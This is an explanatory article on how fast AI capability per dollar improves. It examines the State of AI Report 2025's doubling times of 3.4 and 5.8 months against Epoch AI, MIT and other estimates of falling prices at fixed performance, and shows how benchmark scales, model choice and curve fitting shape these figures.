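# How fast AI capability per dollar doubles: the State of AI Report's estimate and its rivals

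## What does it mean for AI capability per dollar to double?

AI capability per dollar is the performance an AI model delivers for the money its users pay. It was doubling every 3.4 months for Google and every 5.8 months for OpenAI, according to Air Street Press (2025), the newsletter of the investor Nathan Benaich. The figures appeared in Benaich's essay launching the *State of AI Report 2025* (2025), which he and the venture capital firm Air Street Capital published on October 9 of that year. The essay gave the two rates in a single line and did not define the measure. Interpreting the rates takes some knowledge of how AI companies charge for their models and how testers score them.

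### Tokens and prices

The models in question are large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text that take text in and write text in reply. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. Developers buy inference by the token, a unit of text that is often only part of a word. Companies quote prices per million tokens, with one price for input, the text the customer sends, and a higher one for output, the text the model writes. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 for input and $40 for output, according to *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”* (Willison, 2026), a running log of model prices by the software developer Simon Willison. The same companies' small models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, each cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, an eightieth as much. Many providers also discount cached input, which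 is text they have already processed for an earlier request and can reuse.

Two prices are awkward to set against one score, so analysts average them into a blended price. A common blend assumes three input tokens for every output token:

blended price = (3 × input price + output price) / 4

That comes to $16 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.20 for GPT-6 Luna. The weights are a guess about how people use models, and they can become outdated. An earlier edition of *Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, used the 3-to-1 blend. The current edition assumes seven cached input tokens and two fresh ones for each output token, which suits software agents that reread the same material many times. With those weights, GPT-6.2 Astra's blended price is $5.88, about a third of the old figure, even though OpenAI's prices are the same in both calculations.

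Tokens are not a standard unit either. Models split text differently, so a million tokens from one company may hold more text than a million from another. Artificial Analysis therefore also calculates a cost per task, which is the number of tokens a model uses on a task multiplied by their price. The token price alone can be a poor guide to this cost, especially for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

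### Benchmarks and indices

Testers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and usually score a model by the share it gets right. Any one benchmark covers a narrow range of skills and is of little use once the best models are close to full marks, so several groups combine many benchmarks into one number.

The best known of these numbers is probably the Intelligence Index. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). One test has 132 problems in which a model must change the code of real open-source programs. Another has 3,000 factual questions and gives separate credit for not guessing.

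Building such an index involves choices that measuring the models can't settle. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that makes up 15% of the index, produces an Elo rating like those used in chess, where only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Artificial Analysis converts this rating to a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the firm divided by 1,000 instead, the same gain would add 1.5 points.

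The tests in an index change too, so scores from different versions do not belong on one trend line. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and reweighted its index, and later versions changed it further. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, at its highest effort setting, scored 62 in the September 2026 results from Artificial Analysis (2026), but the firm's page for the same model now lists it at 37. Dividing both scores by the same price would suggest that the model's capability per dollar had dropped by two fifths, when only the index had changed.

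### The cost–performance frontier

Once every model has a price and a score, it becomes possible to ask which models are worth buying at all. A model is on the cost–performance frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, if no other model is at least as capable and cheaper, or more capable at the same price. Suppose that five invented models are on the market:

| Model | Blended price per million tokens | Score | Points per dollar | On the frontier? |
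|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.20 | 20 | 100 | Yes |
| B | $1 | 35 | 35 | Yes |
| C | $2 | 30 | 15 | No |
| D | $4 | 50 | 12.5 | Yes |
| E | $16 | 60 | 3.75 | Yes |

A model is on the frontier if it scores higher than every cheaper model. A qualifies because no model is cheaper, and B qualifies because it scores 35 to A's 20. C costs twice as much as B and scores five points less, so B dominates it, and a buyer who trusts the scores has no reason to choose C. D and E each score higher than every cheaper model, so they qualify too. The frontier does not rank these four models. A buyer whose work needs a score of 45 has to pay for D, even if A is better value.

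Two of Meta's models show this kind of trade-off. In November 2026 the large Muse Wonder scored 44 on the Intelligence Index at $6.95 per task, and the small Muse Ember scored 36 at $0.14, about a fiftieth of the cost, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). Neither dominates the other, but Ember does dominate Claude Haiku 5.5, which also scored 36 and cost $0.41 per task, even though Ember and Haiku have the same listed prices for ordinary input and output. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes Ember's place on the frontier by saying that "no model scores higher for less per task."

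Muse Wonder was the better of two models from one company, but it was probably not on the frontier for the wider market. In figures that Willison collected in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 and cost $2,407 to run on the whole index, compared with $5,733 for Wonder.

### Three prices that may or may not fall

New models push the frontier outward, and people loosely call this AI getting cheaper. They may mean any of three quantities, which can change very differently. Suppose that a year after the table above, a company releases model F, which costs $0.50 and scores 52, while models A to E stay on sale at their old prices.

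**The listed price of one model** stays constant in this example, but in practice it can rise or fall. Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon at $2 for input and $10 for output until the end of November 2026, and announced in advance that both prices would double on December 1, as Willison noted. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra did, but it is a new model in the same family, so the comparison mixes a change in price with a change in capability.

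**The fixed-performance price** is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a chosen benchmark score on a given date. *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, describes it as the "price per token at an equivalent performance level". In the invented market, the price of a score of 50 has fallen from $4 to $0.50, a factor of eight, but a score of 60 still costs $16 and a score of 20 still costs $0.20. Each fixed-performance price applies only to a particular score, so Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts a separate line for each of several thresholds.

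Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025) gives a much-quoted example. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 64.8% on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In November 2022, that level of performance cost $20 per million tokens. By October 2024, a small Google model offered it for $0.07.

**A performance score divided by a price** is capability per dollar in the literal sense, and Benaich's 2025 figures are of this type. It is the hardest of the three measures to interpret because the improvement depends on which models are compared. Model F delivers 104 points per dollar, which is eight times as many as D, the model it most obviously replaces, but only 4% more than A, which already delivered 100.

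Comparisons of capability per dollar also depend on where zero is on the scale. Muse Ember delivers about 257 index points per dollar spent on a task and Muse Wonder about 6.3, a ratio of roughly 41. If the index counted only points above 30, on the view that a score of 30 has become trivial, the models would keep the same order and the same gaps between their scores, but the ratio would fall to about 21. Dividing scores by dollars makes sense only if a score of zero means no capability, and on most AI indices the designers simply chose where to put zero.

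For example, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Because that growth is linear, the score has no fixed doubling time. If such a score is divided by a price that falls by a constant percentage each year, nearly all the exponential growth in the ratio comes from the price.

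A fixed-performance price largely avoids this problem. It uses the scale only to decide which models meet a threshold, so stretching the scale or moving its zero changes nothing, provided the threshold moves too. In *State of AI Report 2026*, Benaich (2026) turned to a figure of this kind, Epoch AI's estimate that reaching a fixed score has become 47% cheaper each quarter, or about 13-fold a year. That is close to the 2025 rate for Google, but the two numbers measure different things.

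### From months to yearly factors

Some researchers report a doubling time in months and others a factor per year, and converting between them takes one line of algebra. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in *t* months. Setting *t* to 12 gives the yearly factor *F*, and solving for *d* gives the way back:

F = 2^(12/d)

d = 12 ln 2 / ln F

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Google's doubling time of 3.4 months gives an exponent of 12/3.4, or about 3.53, and a yearly factor of 2^3.53, or about 11.5. OpenAI's 5.8 months gives an exponent of about 2.07 and a yearly factor of about 4.2. If the score stayed the same and only the price changed, prices would fall by 91% and 76% a year, respectively.

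Small differences in *d* produce large differences in growth. The two doubling times are only 2.4 months apart, yet after two years at these rates Google's capability per dollar would have grown about 133-fold and OpenAI's about 18-fold. An error of one month also matters. If Google's doubling time had been 4.4 months, its yearly factor would have been 6.6.

For a price series, *d* is the halving time, and the number of months between the two prices replaces 12. Stanford HAI reports a price drop from $20 to $0.07, a factor of about 286. November 2022 to October 2024 is 23 months, which makes the halving time 2.8 months. Stanford HAI gives the interval as approximately 18 months, which would make the halving time 2.2 months.

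For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more computing performance each year since 2023, a doubling time of 1.7 years (with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3). It divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by what buyers had paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

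Better chips alone would therefore multiply capability per dollar by about 1.5 a year, if capability kept pace with computing power. Dividing the headline figures by 1.5 leaves a nearly eightfold yearly gain for Google and a nearly threefold one for OpenAI. This estimate is rough, because Epoch AI uses the peak performance listed on chips' specification sheets, and data centers keep using old chips alongside new ones. Still, most of the claimed improvement must come from something else. Models may need less computation to give an equally good answer, companies may accept lower profit margins, or some of the growth may be an artifact of the scale used for the scores.

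## How did the State of AI Report arrive at 3.4 and 5.8 months?

The two rates come from a 313-slide deck that Benaich prepared with three named collaborators and 17 reviewers. In the thread announcing the deck, Benaich named Artificial Analysis as the data source, but the launch material leaves out most of the method. The launch essay from Air Street Press says of the rates only that "more predictable gains are driving more investment".

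The essay doesn't say which models Benaich compared, when the series began and ended, whether the price was for input, output or a blend, or how Benaich fitted a rate to the data. Each of these choices can change the answer, so nobody could reproduce 3.4 or 5.8 months from the essay alone. The essay also gives no margin of error. Readers can start looking for these details on Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report* page, which links to downloadable evidence, with methodology, for the 2025 edition. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a research paper that also uses Artificial Analysis' prices, explains that it took them from archived web pages dating from April 2024 to October 2025 and kept only the lowest input and output prices.

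### A second, slower set of figures

Some coverage says capability per dollar doubles every three to eight months. The range comes from a video in which the commentator Nate B. Jones went through the deck, and Learning Library's *AI Infrastructure Wars and Cost Curve* has the transcript. Jones described estimates from two leaderboards, Artificial Analysis and LMArena. LMArena is a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Google's doubling time was 3.4 months on Artificial Analysis but 5.7 months on LMArena.

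Jones gave no LMArena figure for OpenAI. One guess is that it was about eight months, which would explain the top of the range and fit the doubling time of "6-8 months" in *The State of AI Report 2025*, a blog post about the deck (Dubach, 2025). But Jones also said that capability per dollar was doubling three to seven times faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. That fits doubling times of 3.4 and 5.8 months, whereas a doubling time of eight months would be only two to three times faster.

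Geeky Gadgets repeated Jones's range but attributed it to a "2026 State of AI Report", although the video was about the 2025 edition. The actual 2026 edition came out on October 8, 2026. In its launch essay, Benaich used Epoch AI's estimate and gave no doubling times for individual companies, so the essay doesn't update the 2025 rates. Those rates are also missing from the key stories in his current summary of the 2025 edition, though that doesn't mean he has withdrawn them.

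### The Intelligence Index in 2025

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index during the year that the deck covers. In early 2025 the index combined seven tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025). By the autumn, version 3.0 had ten, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q3 2025* (2025):

- MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which ask difficult academic questions
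- LiveCodeBench and SciCode, which test programming
- AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition
- IFBench, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly
- AA-LCR, which tests reasoning over long documents
- Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench Telecom, in which a model works as an agent, using a computer's command line or handling customer support

Another slide in Benaich's deck uses an Intelligence Index with "10 evaluations". That matches version 3.0, so the doubling times are probably based on that version too.

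OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score on version 3.0, at 68, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60. The scale stops at 100, so a rate of several doublings a year has to come mostly from falling prices. If Benaich simply divided scores by prices, and Google's score had doubled from 30 to 60 in a year, its price would still have had to fall by a factor of almost six to produce an 11.5-fold rise. If OpenAI's score had also doubled, its price would have had to fall by about half to produce a 4.2-fold rise.

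Later versions of the index make the calculation hard to repeat. GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5, led version 4.0 with a score of only 51, according to BestHub's *What 2025's AI Landscape Reveals*, a summary of Artificial Analysis' year-end report. No test in the current version shares a name with one in version 3.0. Artificial Analysis also revised its method for calculating cost per task on July 30, 2026, which slightly raised its estimates.

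Extending Benaich's series would therefore require either keeping the 2025 scores, which don't cover newer models, or retesting the old models on the new index. Retesting would probably change the rate. A harder test can remove most of a weak model's score but a smaller share of a strong one's, which makes the growth between them look faster.

### Moving the zero

As with the two Muse models, score per dollar depends on where the scale puts its zero. An example shows how much that choice can change a doubling time. Suppose a company's model scores 40 and costs $10 per million tokens, and a year later its successor scores 50 and costs $2. The old model scores 4 points per dollar and the new one 25, so capability per dollar has risen 6.25 times. By the conversion formula given earlier, it has doubled every 4.5 months.

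Now subtract 30 from every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The old model then delivers 1 point per dollar and the new one 10, which makes the rise tenfold and the doubling time 3.6 months. In general, if *c* is the number subtracted from every score,

growth = (old price / new price) × (new score − c) / (old score − c)

The first factor is 5 whatever the scale. The second depends on *c*:

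| Change to every score | Old model's score | New model's score | Growth in score per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 100 | 140 | 150 | 5.4 times | 5.0 months |
| None | 40 | 50 | 6.25 times | 4.5 months |
| Subtract 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| Subtract 39 | 1 | 11 | 55 times | 2.1 months |
| Ignore scores and use price alone | – | – | 5 times | 5.2 months |

The models and their prices are the same in every row. An analyst could report any doubling time above zero and below 5.2 months by choosing a suitable zero point.

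Subtracting a constant from a benchmark score is sometimes sensible. Each GPQA Diamond question has four answer choices, so a model that guesses at random will get about 25% right. An analyst could reasonably count only the points above 25, which would show faster growth than the raw score. But a composite of ten different tests has no single score that corresponds to zero capability.

Voting-based ratings have the same problem in a purer form. LMArena turns people's votes into chess-style ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other:

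chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating wouldn't change its predictions. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists LMArena ratings from 1,503 down to 1,424 in March 2026. The 79-point gap means people would prefer the higher-rated model about 61% of the time. Dividing the higher rating by the lower suggests that the higher-rated model is 5.5% more capable. If LMArena's ratings had started 1,400 points lower, the same division would make it 4.3 times as capable.

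A gain of 100 points on an LMArena rating of 1,400 raises the score by only 7%, so nearly all the growth in score per dollar must come from cheaper tokens. This may be why Google's doubling time is longer on LMArena. Doubling every 5.7 months gives a 4.3-fold rise in a year, compared with 11.5-fold at 3.4 months. If both figures cover the same models and prices, which Jones doesn't say, the choice of leaderboard accounts for the 2.7-fold difference between them.

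Artificial Analysis now tracks trends over time with a separate Progress Index, but using it wouldn't fix the problem. The index uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. But the method depends on the gap between ability and difficulty, so its zero is also set by convention. The choice of zero doesn't affect Artificial Analysis' price charts, which use the index only to set thresholds and so, like Epoch AI's estimate, track the price of a fixed level of performance.

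### Following a single company

Even with a perfect scale, a trend for one company would depend heavily on which of its models the analyst included. Suppose that the company in the example also sold a small model at the start, which scored 30 and cost $1, and that a year later it replaced this with one that scores 35 and costs $0.25. There are now four ways to measure the same company's progress over the same year:

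| First model | Last model | Points per dollar | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | 4 to 25 | 4.5 months |
| Small | Small | 30 to 140 | 5.4 months |
| Large | Small | 4 to 140 | 2.3 months |
| Small | Large | 30 to 25 | None, because the ratio fell |

Comparing large models with large ones, or small with small, gives fairly similar doubling times. Starting with one size and ending with the other can more than halve the doubling time or make progress look like decline. OpenAI's range of models was wide enough for this to matter. Artificial Analysis' price chart from autumn 2025 includes GPT-4, o1-preview, GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, so a curve for OpenAI could have started and ended at several different models.

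An expensive first model makes any trend look steeper. If a company's capability per dollar rises fourfold in a year, the doubling time is six months. If the company had charged twice as much for the first model because it had no competition yet, the rise would be eightfold and the doubling time four months. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, may be an example. By the end of 2025, the token price of matching it had fallen 128-fold, according to BestHub. A trend that starts with such a model reflects the end of a temporary advantage as well as any improvement in technology.

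Fitting a line through every release, instead of using only the first and last, would reduce the effect of one odd price. But a company releases only a few major models a year, so one outlier can still change the line's slope. An analyst could test for this by dropping each model in turn and seeing how much the doubling time changes. With so few points, a figure given to a tenth of a month is probably more precise than the data justify.

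Companies can also change their prices for commercial reasons. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a review from DeepLearning.AI, repeats the deck's example of GPT-5, which cost 12 times less than Anthropic's Claude Opus for roughly comparable performance. If Anthropic had matched OpenAI's price, Claude Opus's capability per dollar would have immediately risen 12-fold without any change to the model, equivalent to about a year of progress at Google's reported rate. Conversely, Google's announced doubling of Gemini 4 prices would halve those models' capability per dollar.

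### Was Google more efficient than OpenAI?

Efficiency could partly explain Google's faster rate, but only if Google's efficiency advantage grew over the period. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers, and Artificial Analysis described it as the most vertically integrated company in the industry. A constant advantage would make its models cheaper throughout the period without changing the doubling time.

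Google could also have improved faster because it started from a worse position, or because it accepted lower profit margins to win customers. Prices alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because a price reflects both the cost of running the model and the company's chosen profit margin.

A faster rate also doesn't mean better value. Suppose that OpenAI's models began with four times as much capability per dollar as Google's. If Google's figure doubled every 3.4 months and OpenAI's every 5.8, OpenAI's lead would halve every 8.2 months, and its models would remain the better value for more than 16 months.

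The LMArena figure is another reason for caution about the headline gap between Google and OpenAI. Google's doubling time differs by 2.3 months between the two leaderboards, almost as much as the 2.4 months that separate the two companies in the headline. The headline gap is therefore weak evidence that Google was more efficient.

### The publisher's interest

According to Benaich's *State of AI Report* reference page, Air Street Capital invests in AI companies, usually between $500,000 and $10 million at a time, and no AI vendor or lab sponsors the report, which is free to read and share under an open license. In the 2026 launch essay, Benaich named five of the firm's investments while discussing their fields: Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs, Odyssey and Profluent. Benaich acknowledged conflicts of interest in the 2025 edition but did not specify them, according to the DeepLearning.AI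 review.

Dubach warned readers that the report "comes with a lot of bias" for this reason, although the post's example was the report's survey of AI users, not the doubling times. Rapidly falling prices help the case for investing in companies that build products on other firms' models. Still, the scores and prices came from an outside testing company, and Artificial Analysis' own *2025 Year End State of AI Highlights Report* also found that the cost of every level of intelligence kept falling. Benaich's financial interest is a reason to check the speed of the decline, but the launch essay doesn't give readers enough information to do so.

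## How fast does the price of a fixed level of performance fall?

Several research groups have explained their methods in more detail than Benaich did, but most measured the price of a fixed level of performance rather than a score divided by a price. The most prominent recent estimate is Epoch AI's. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that this price has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023, the figure Benaich used in 2026. At that rate, the cost of reaching a given score halves every 3.3 months.

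### Epoch AI's 2026 estimate

Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that Epoch AI's researchers chose five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each benchmark, the researchers found the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years. They measured cost in dollars per question, not per token.

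Roodman and Bye's main example uses GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of about 30 cents per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, which Roodman and Bye put at a 725-fold drop. This is far from typical of the 13-fold annual trend that Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, used it to illustrate. At 13-fold a year, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months, while the drop from o3 to Luna works out at about 81-fold a year.

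The rate also varies by subject. Costs fell by 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year) on games and by 50–52% (16- to 19-fold) on mathematics. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, the cost of a given score changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026), so an estimate ending in spring 2026 would have shown almost no progress on that test.

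Roodman and Bye call their numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but warn against treating them as exact. They say the 13-fold rate goes back five years, to the full release of GPT-3 in November 2021. The evidence for the first two years is weaker, because Epoch AI's own cost data begin in 2023 and the earlier figures are partly extrapolated.

Their headline comparison is that AI's price fell four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. "Times faster" seems to refer to halving times. According to TechSpot, battery costs fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024. That is a halving roughly every five years, about 18 times as long as AI's 3.3 months.

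### New levels get cheaper fastest

The 13-fold average combines a fast early decline in cost with a slower later one. When a model first reaches a performance level, the cost of matching it falls by 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, halving every 1.9 months. Two years later, the cost falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, halving every 5.4 months.

Consider a batch of questions that costs $100 when a level of performance is first reached. If the price decline slows evenly from the first rate to the second, the batch would cost about $2.70 after one year, a 37-fold drop, and $0.29 after two, a further 9-fold drop.

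Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium while it is the only one offering a given level of performance, until competitors and better technology bring the price down. If so, the price falls early on partly because the company loses this premium, as may have happened with o1.

Because of this pattern, any single halving time depends partly on which performance levels the analyst chose. A study of scores that models reached only recently will find a faster decline than a study of old scores, even if both use the same market and prices. A buyer whose work needs only a two-year-old level of performance should therefore plan on prices halving about twice a year, not every two months.

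### Epoch AI's 2025 study, step by step

In March 2025 Epoch AI had published an earlier and simpler analysis, and its much higher numbers are still in circulation. It used six benchmarks and worked as follows:

1. Choose a threshold. Each time a new model beat every earlier one on a benchmark, its score became a threshold.
2. Go through the models in order of release. Keep a model if it meets the threshold and costs less per million tokens than every earlier model that met it.
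3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of price against release date, provided at least four models remain. The slope of the line gives the yearly factor.

Epoch AI's estimates of the price decline ranged from 9-fold a year (a halving time of 3.8 months) to 900-fold (1.2 months), with a median of 50-fold (2.1 months). When Epoch AI dropped all data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200-fold (1.6 months). Epoch AI took the increase as a sign that price declines had recently sped up, but cautioned that the fastest trends were also the newest and might not last.

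Earlier estimates were lower. In November 2024, the venture capital firm a16z found that the price of a fixed MMLU score was falling about tenfold a year.

The series for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond shows how the method works, and how fragile it can be. GPT-4 scored 33%, and six models qualified:

| Model | Release date | Score | Actual price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
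| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 33 | $37.50 | $53.03 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 50 | $15.00 | $4.68 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 36 | $6.00 | $1.49 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 33 | $0.50 | $1.38 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | 39 | $0.13 | $0.70 |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | 53 | $0.12 | $0.08 |

Between the first model and the last, the price fell by a factor of about 312 in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch AI reported 40-fold because its fitted line starts above GPT-4's real price and ends below Phi 4's. Most of the decline came between late February and early May 2024, when the price dropped from $6 to $0.13. Over the next seven months it fell by one more cent. A straight line can't match a sharp drop followed by a nearly flat stretch, and the line that comes closest to all six points is steeper than one joining the first and last.

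If Phi 4 had cost $0.14 instead of $0.12, it would not have undercut Gemini 1.5 Flash, and step 2 would have excluded it. A line through the other five models gives about 75-fold a year. Raising one price by two cents would therefore have nearly doubled the reported rate, even though a higher price should make progress look slower. The method counts a period only if it contains a new record low, so a long stretch of flat prices at the end of a series has no effect. The series also can never rise, even if a company doubles the price of its cheapest qualifying model.

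The scores are also somewhat noisy. GPT-4's 33% is a low threshold, only eight points above random guessing. Claude 3 Haiku barely exceeded it, and Epoch AI puts the standard error of its GPQA scores at around three percentage points.

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of this study because they use so many tokens. It also checked whether the cost of running a whole test had fallen as fast as the price per token. Of the six cases it examined, the one with the largest gap showed the cost falling 200-fold a year and the token price 400-fold. The corresponding halving times are close, at 1.6 months for the cost and 1.4 months for the token price.

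### What better algorithms contribute

A research group at MIT, led by Hans Gundlach, found a slower decline and tried to separate its causes. In *The Price of Progress*, the group multiplied the tokens each model had used on a benchmark by the token prices of the time, which gave the cost of running the whole test. It then fitted an equation of this form to models on the cost–performance frontier:

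log(cost) = a + b × performance + c × time

Performance enters the equation as the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, because each extra percentage point is harder to gain near 100%. The value of *c* shows how fast the cost of a fixed level of performance changes.

On GPQA Diamond the cost fell 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5. On a set of mock AIME problems, it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). The group summarized its results as 5- to 10-fold a year, or a halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but the interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the data don't rule out an increase in cost.

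To isolate the contribution of algorithms, the group needed to remove two other influences on price.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and sell access to it, so competition between hosts should keep the price close to the cost of running the model. The group therefore repeated its analysis with open-weight models only. Among these, the cost of a fixed level of performance fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold a year on AIME.

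Epoch AI earlier estimated that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls by 30% a year, or a factor of about 1.43. Dividing the open-weight rates by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware leaves factors of 3.2 and 3.3 a year.

The group attributes this remaining factor of about 3 to better algorithms, in a broad sense that includes improved training data and small models trained on the output of large ones. At that rate, prices would halve every 7.6 months. The pieces multiply back to the totals:

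GPQA Diamond: 3.2 × 1.43 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3

AIME: 3.3 × 1.43 × 2.5 ≈ 11.7

The last factor in each line is the gap between all models and open-weight ones, which the MIT group attributes mainly to competition. If that is right, algorithms contributed about the same amount on both tests, and competition explains most of the difference between the tests.

The weak point is that "algorithms" covers whatever remains after the other factors are removed. The interval for the GPQA figure runs from 1.5 to 6.8. The result also depends on looking only at frontier models. When the group included every open-weight model, costs on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, less than cheaper hardware alone would imply. The group attributes the slower declines outside the frontier to developers also optimizing for speed and for skills that a given benchmark doesn't test.

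Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues had already tried another way to remove the effect of hardware, comparing old and new open-weight models at 2025 prices so that all of them ran on current machines. Sorting the models into bands by score gave a price decline of about 12-fold a year, a halving time of 3.3 months. A regression across all scores gave a decline of 3- to 4-fold a year, a halving time of 6 to 7.6 months. Both methods are reasonable, and the data were very similar.

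### Why the MIT figures are lower than Epoch AI's

The MIT group gives three reasons why its rates are so far below Epoch AI's 2025 results. It counted the cost of the whole test instead of the price per token, its data began in April 2024 and so missed the first years of the market, and it had almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Epoch AI did.

Counting whole-test costs probably doesn't fully explain the gap, since Roodman also measured cost per question and still found a 13-fold decline. Timing may explain more, because the MIT data end in November 2025, before the sharp drop in FrontierMath costs. The mix of old and new performance levels matters too. In the MIT data, the cost of scores in the highest GPQA band fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of scores in the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. High scores tend to be recent, so this fits the slowdown with age that Roodman and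 Bye describe.

### Two coding benchmarks

Some of the fastest price declines are on coding tasks. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. GPT-4's June 2023 version cost about $0.60 per task. By August 2025, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B could match its score for about $0.0014 per task, roughly 430 times less. Across accuracy levels from 5% to 55%, the lowest cost of reaching a given accuracy halved about every two months.

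That figure depends on how the analyst fits the curve. Ordinary regression treats all the scatter as error in the costs and gives a halving time of 2.4 months. Treating it as error in the dates gives 1.7 months, and allowing for error in both gives 2.0. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, the same three choices give 2.4, 1.0 and 1.4 months. The Aider results imply yearly price declines of about 31-fold to more than 3,000-fold. WeirdML is the better guide because the Aider series covers only about a year and lacks many small, cheap models.

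A business blog reported an even faster fall in 2026. According to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, the price of one level of performance on the Intelligence Index fell from $1.22 per task in February to $0.022 in August. The price halved about once a month, but this estimate covers only one level over six months, when that level may still have been new.

### Why price tiers fall more slowly

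Other studies report much slower declines because they don't hold performance fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into tiers by market position and price: economy models below $0.50 per million input tokens, mid-tier models from $0.50 to $5, and flagships above $5. Economy prices halved every 1.1 years and mid-tier prices every 1.55 years. The fitted halving time for flagships was 3.59 years, but that number means little because time explained only 3% of the variation in their prices.

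These rates don't contradict Epoch AI's. Du's figures measure what a buyer pays for a typical product in each part of the market, which is a poor measure of the price of a given ability. When GPT-4's level of performance becomes available for $0.13, the cheap model that offers it joins the economy tier, while newer and better models fill the flagship tier, so no tier's prices show the full drop. A model must cost at least $5 to count as a flagship, so flagship prices could stay flat forever even if quality improved every year.

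Prices in Du's own data fall faster if the tiers are ignored. From GPT-3 in June 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, the price fell 600-fold, from $60 to $0.10, halving about every six months. The later model is also far more capable.

### Where 3.4 and 5.8 months fit

The table converts the main results to months. It includes one broader measure, from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which found that quality-adjusted prices across the market fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about half.

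| Estimate | Yearly factor | Doubling or halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro, one Intelligence Index level in 2026 | 56 in six months | 1.0 |
| Epoch AI 2025, full range | 9–900 | 1.2–3.8 |
| Epoch AI 2025, median from 2024 onward | 200 | 1.6 |
| Aider Polyglot and WeirdML, middle estimates | 365 and 65 | 1.4 and 2.0 |
| Roodman and Bye, newly reached level | 75 | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI 2025, median of all data | 50 | 2.1 |
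| GPT-4's GPQA score, fitted line and endpoints | 40 and 27 | 2.3 and 2.5 |
| Roodman and Bye, mathematics | 16–19 | 2.8–3.0 |
| Roodman, average | 13 | 3.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, open-weight models | 3–12 | 3.3–7.6 |
| **State of AI Report 2025, Google** | **11.5** | **3.4** |
| a16z | 10 | 3.6 |
| *The Price of Progress*, overall | 5–10 | 3.6–5.2 |
| Roodman and Bye, games | 7–10 | 3.7–4.2 |
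| Roodman and Bye, two-year-old level | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| **State of AI Report 2025, OpenAI** | **4.2** | **5.8** |
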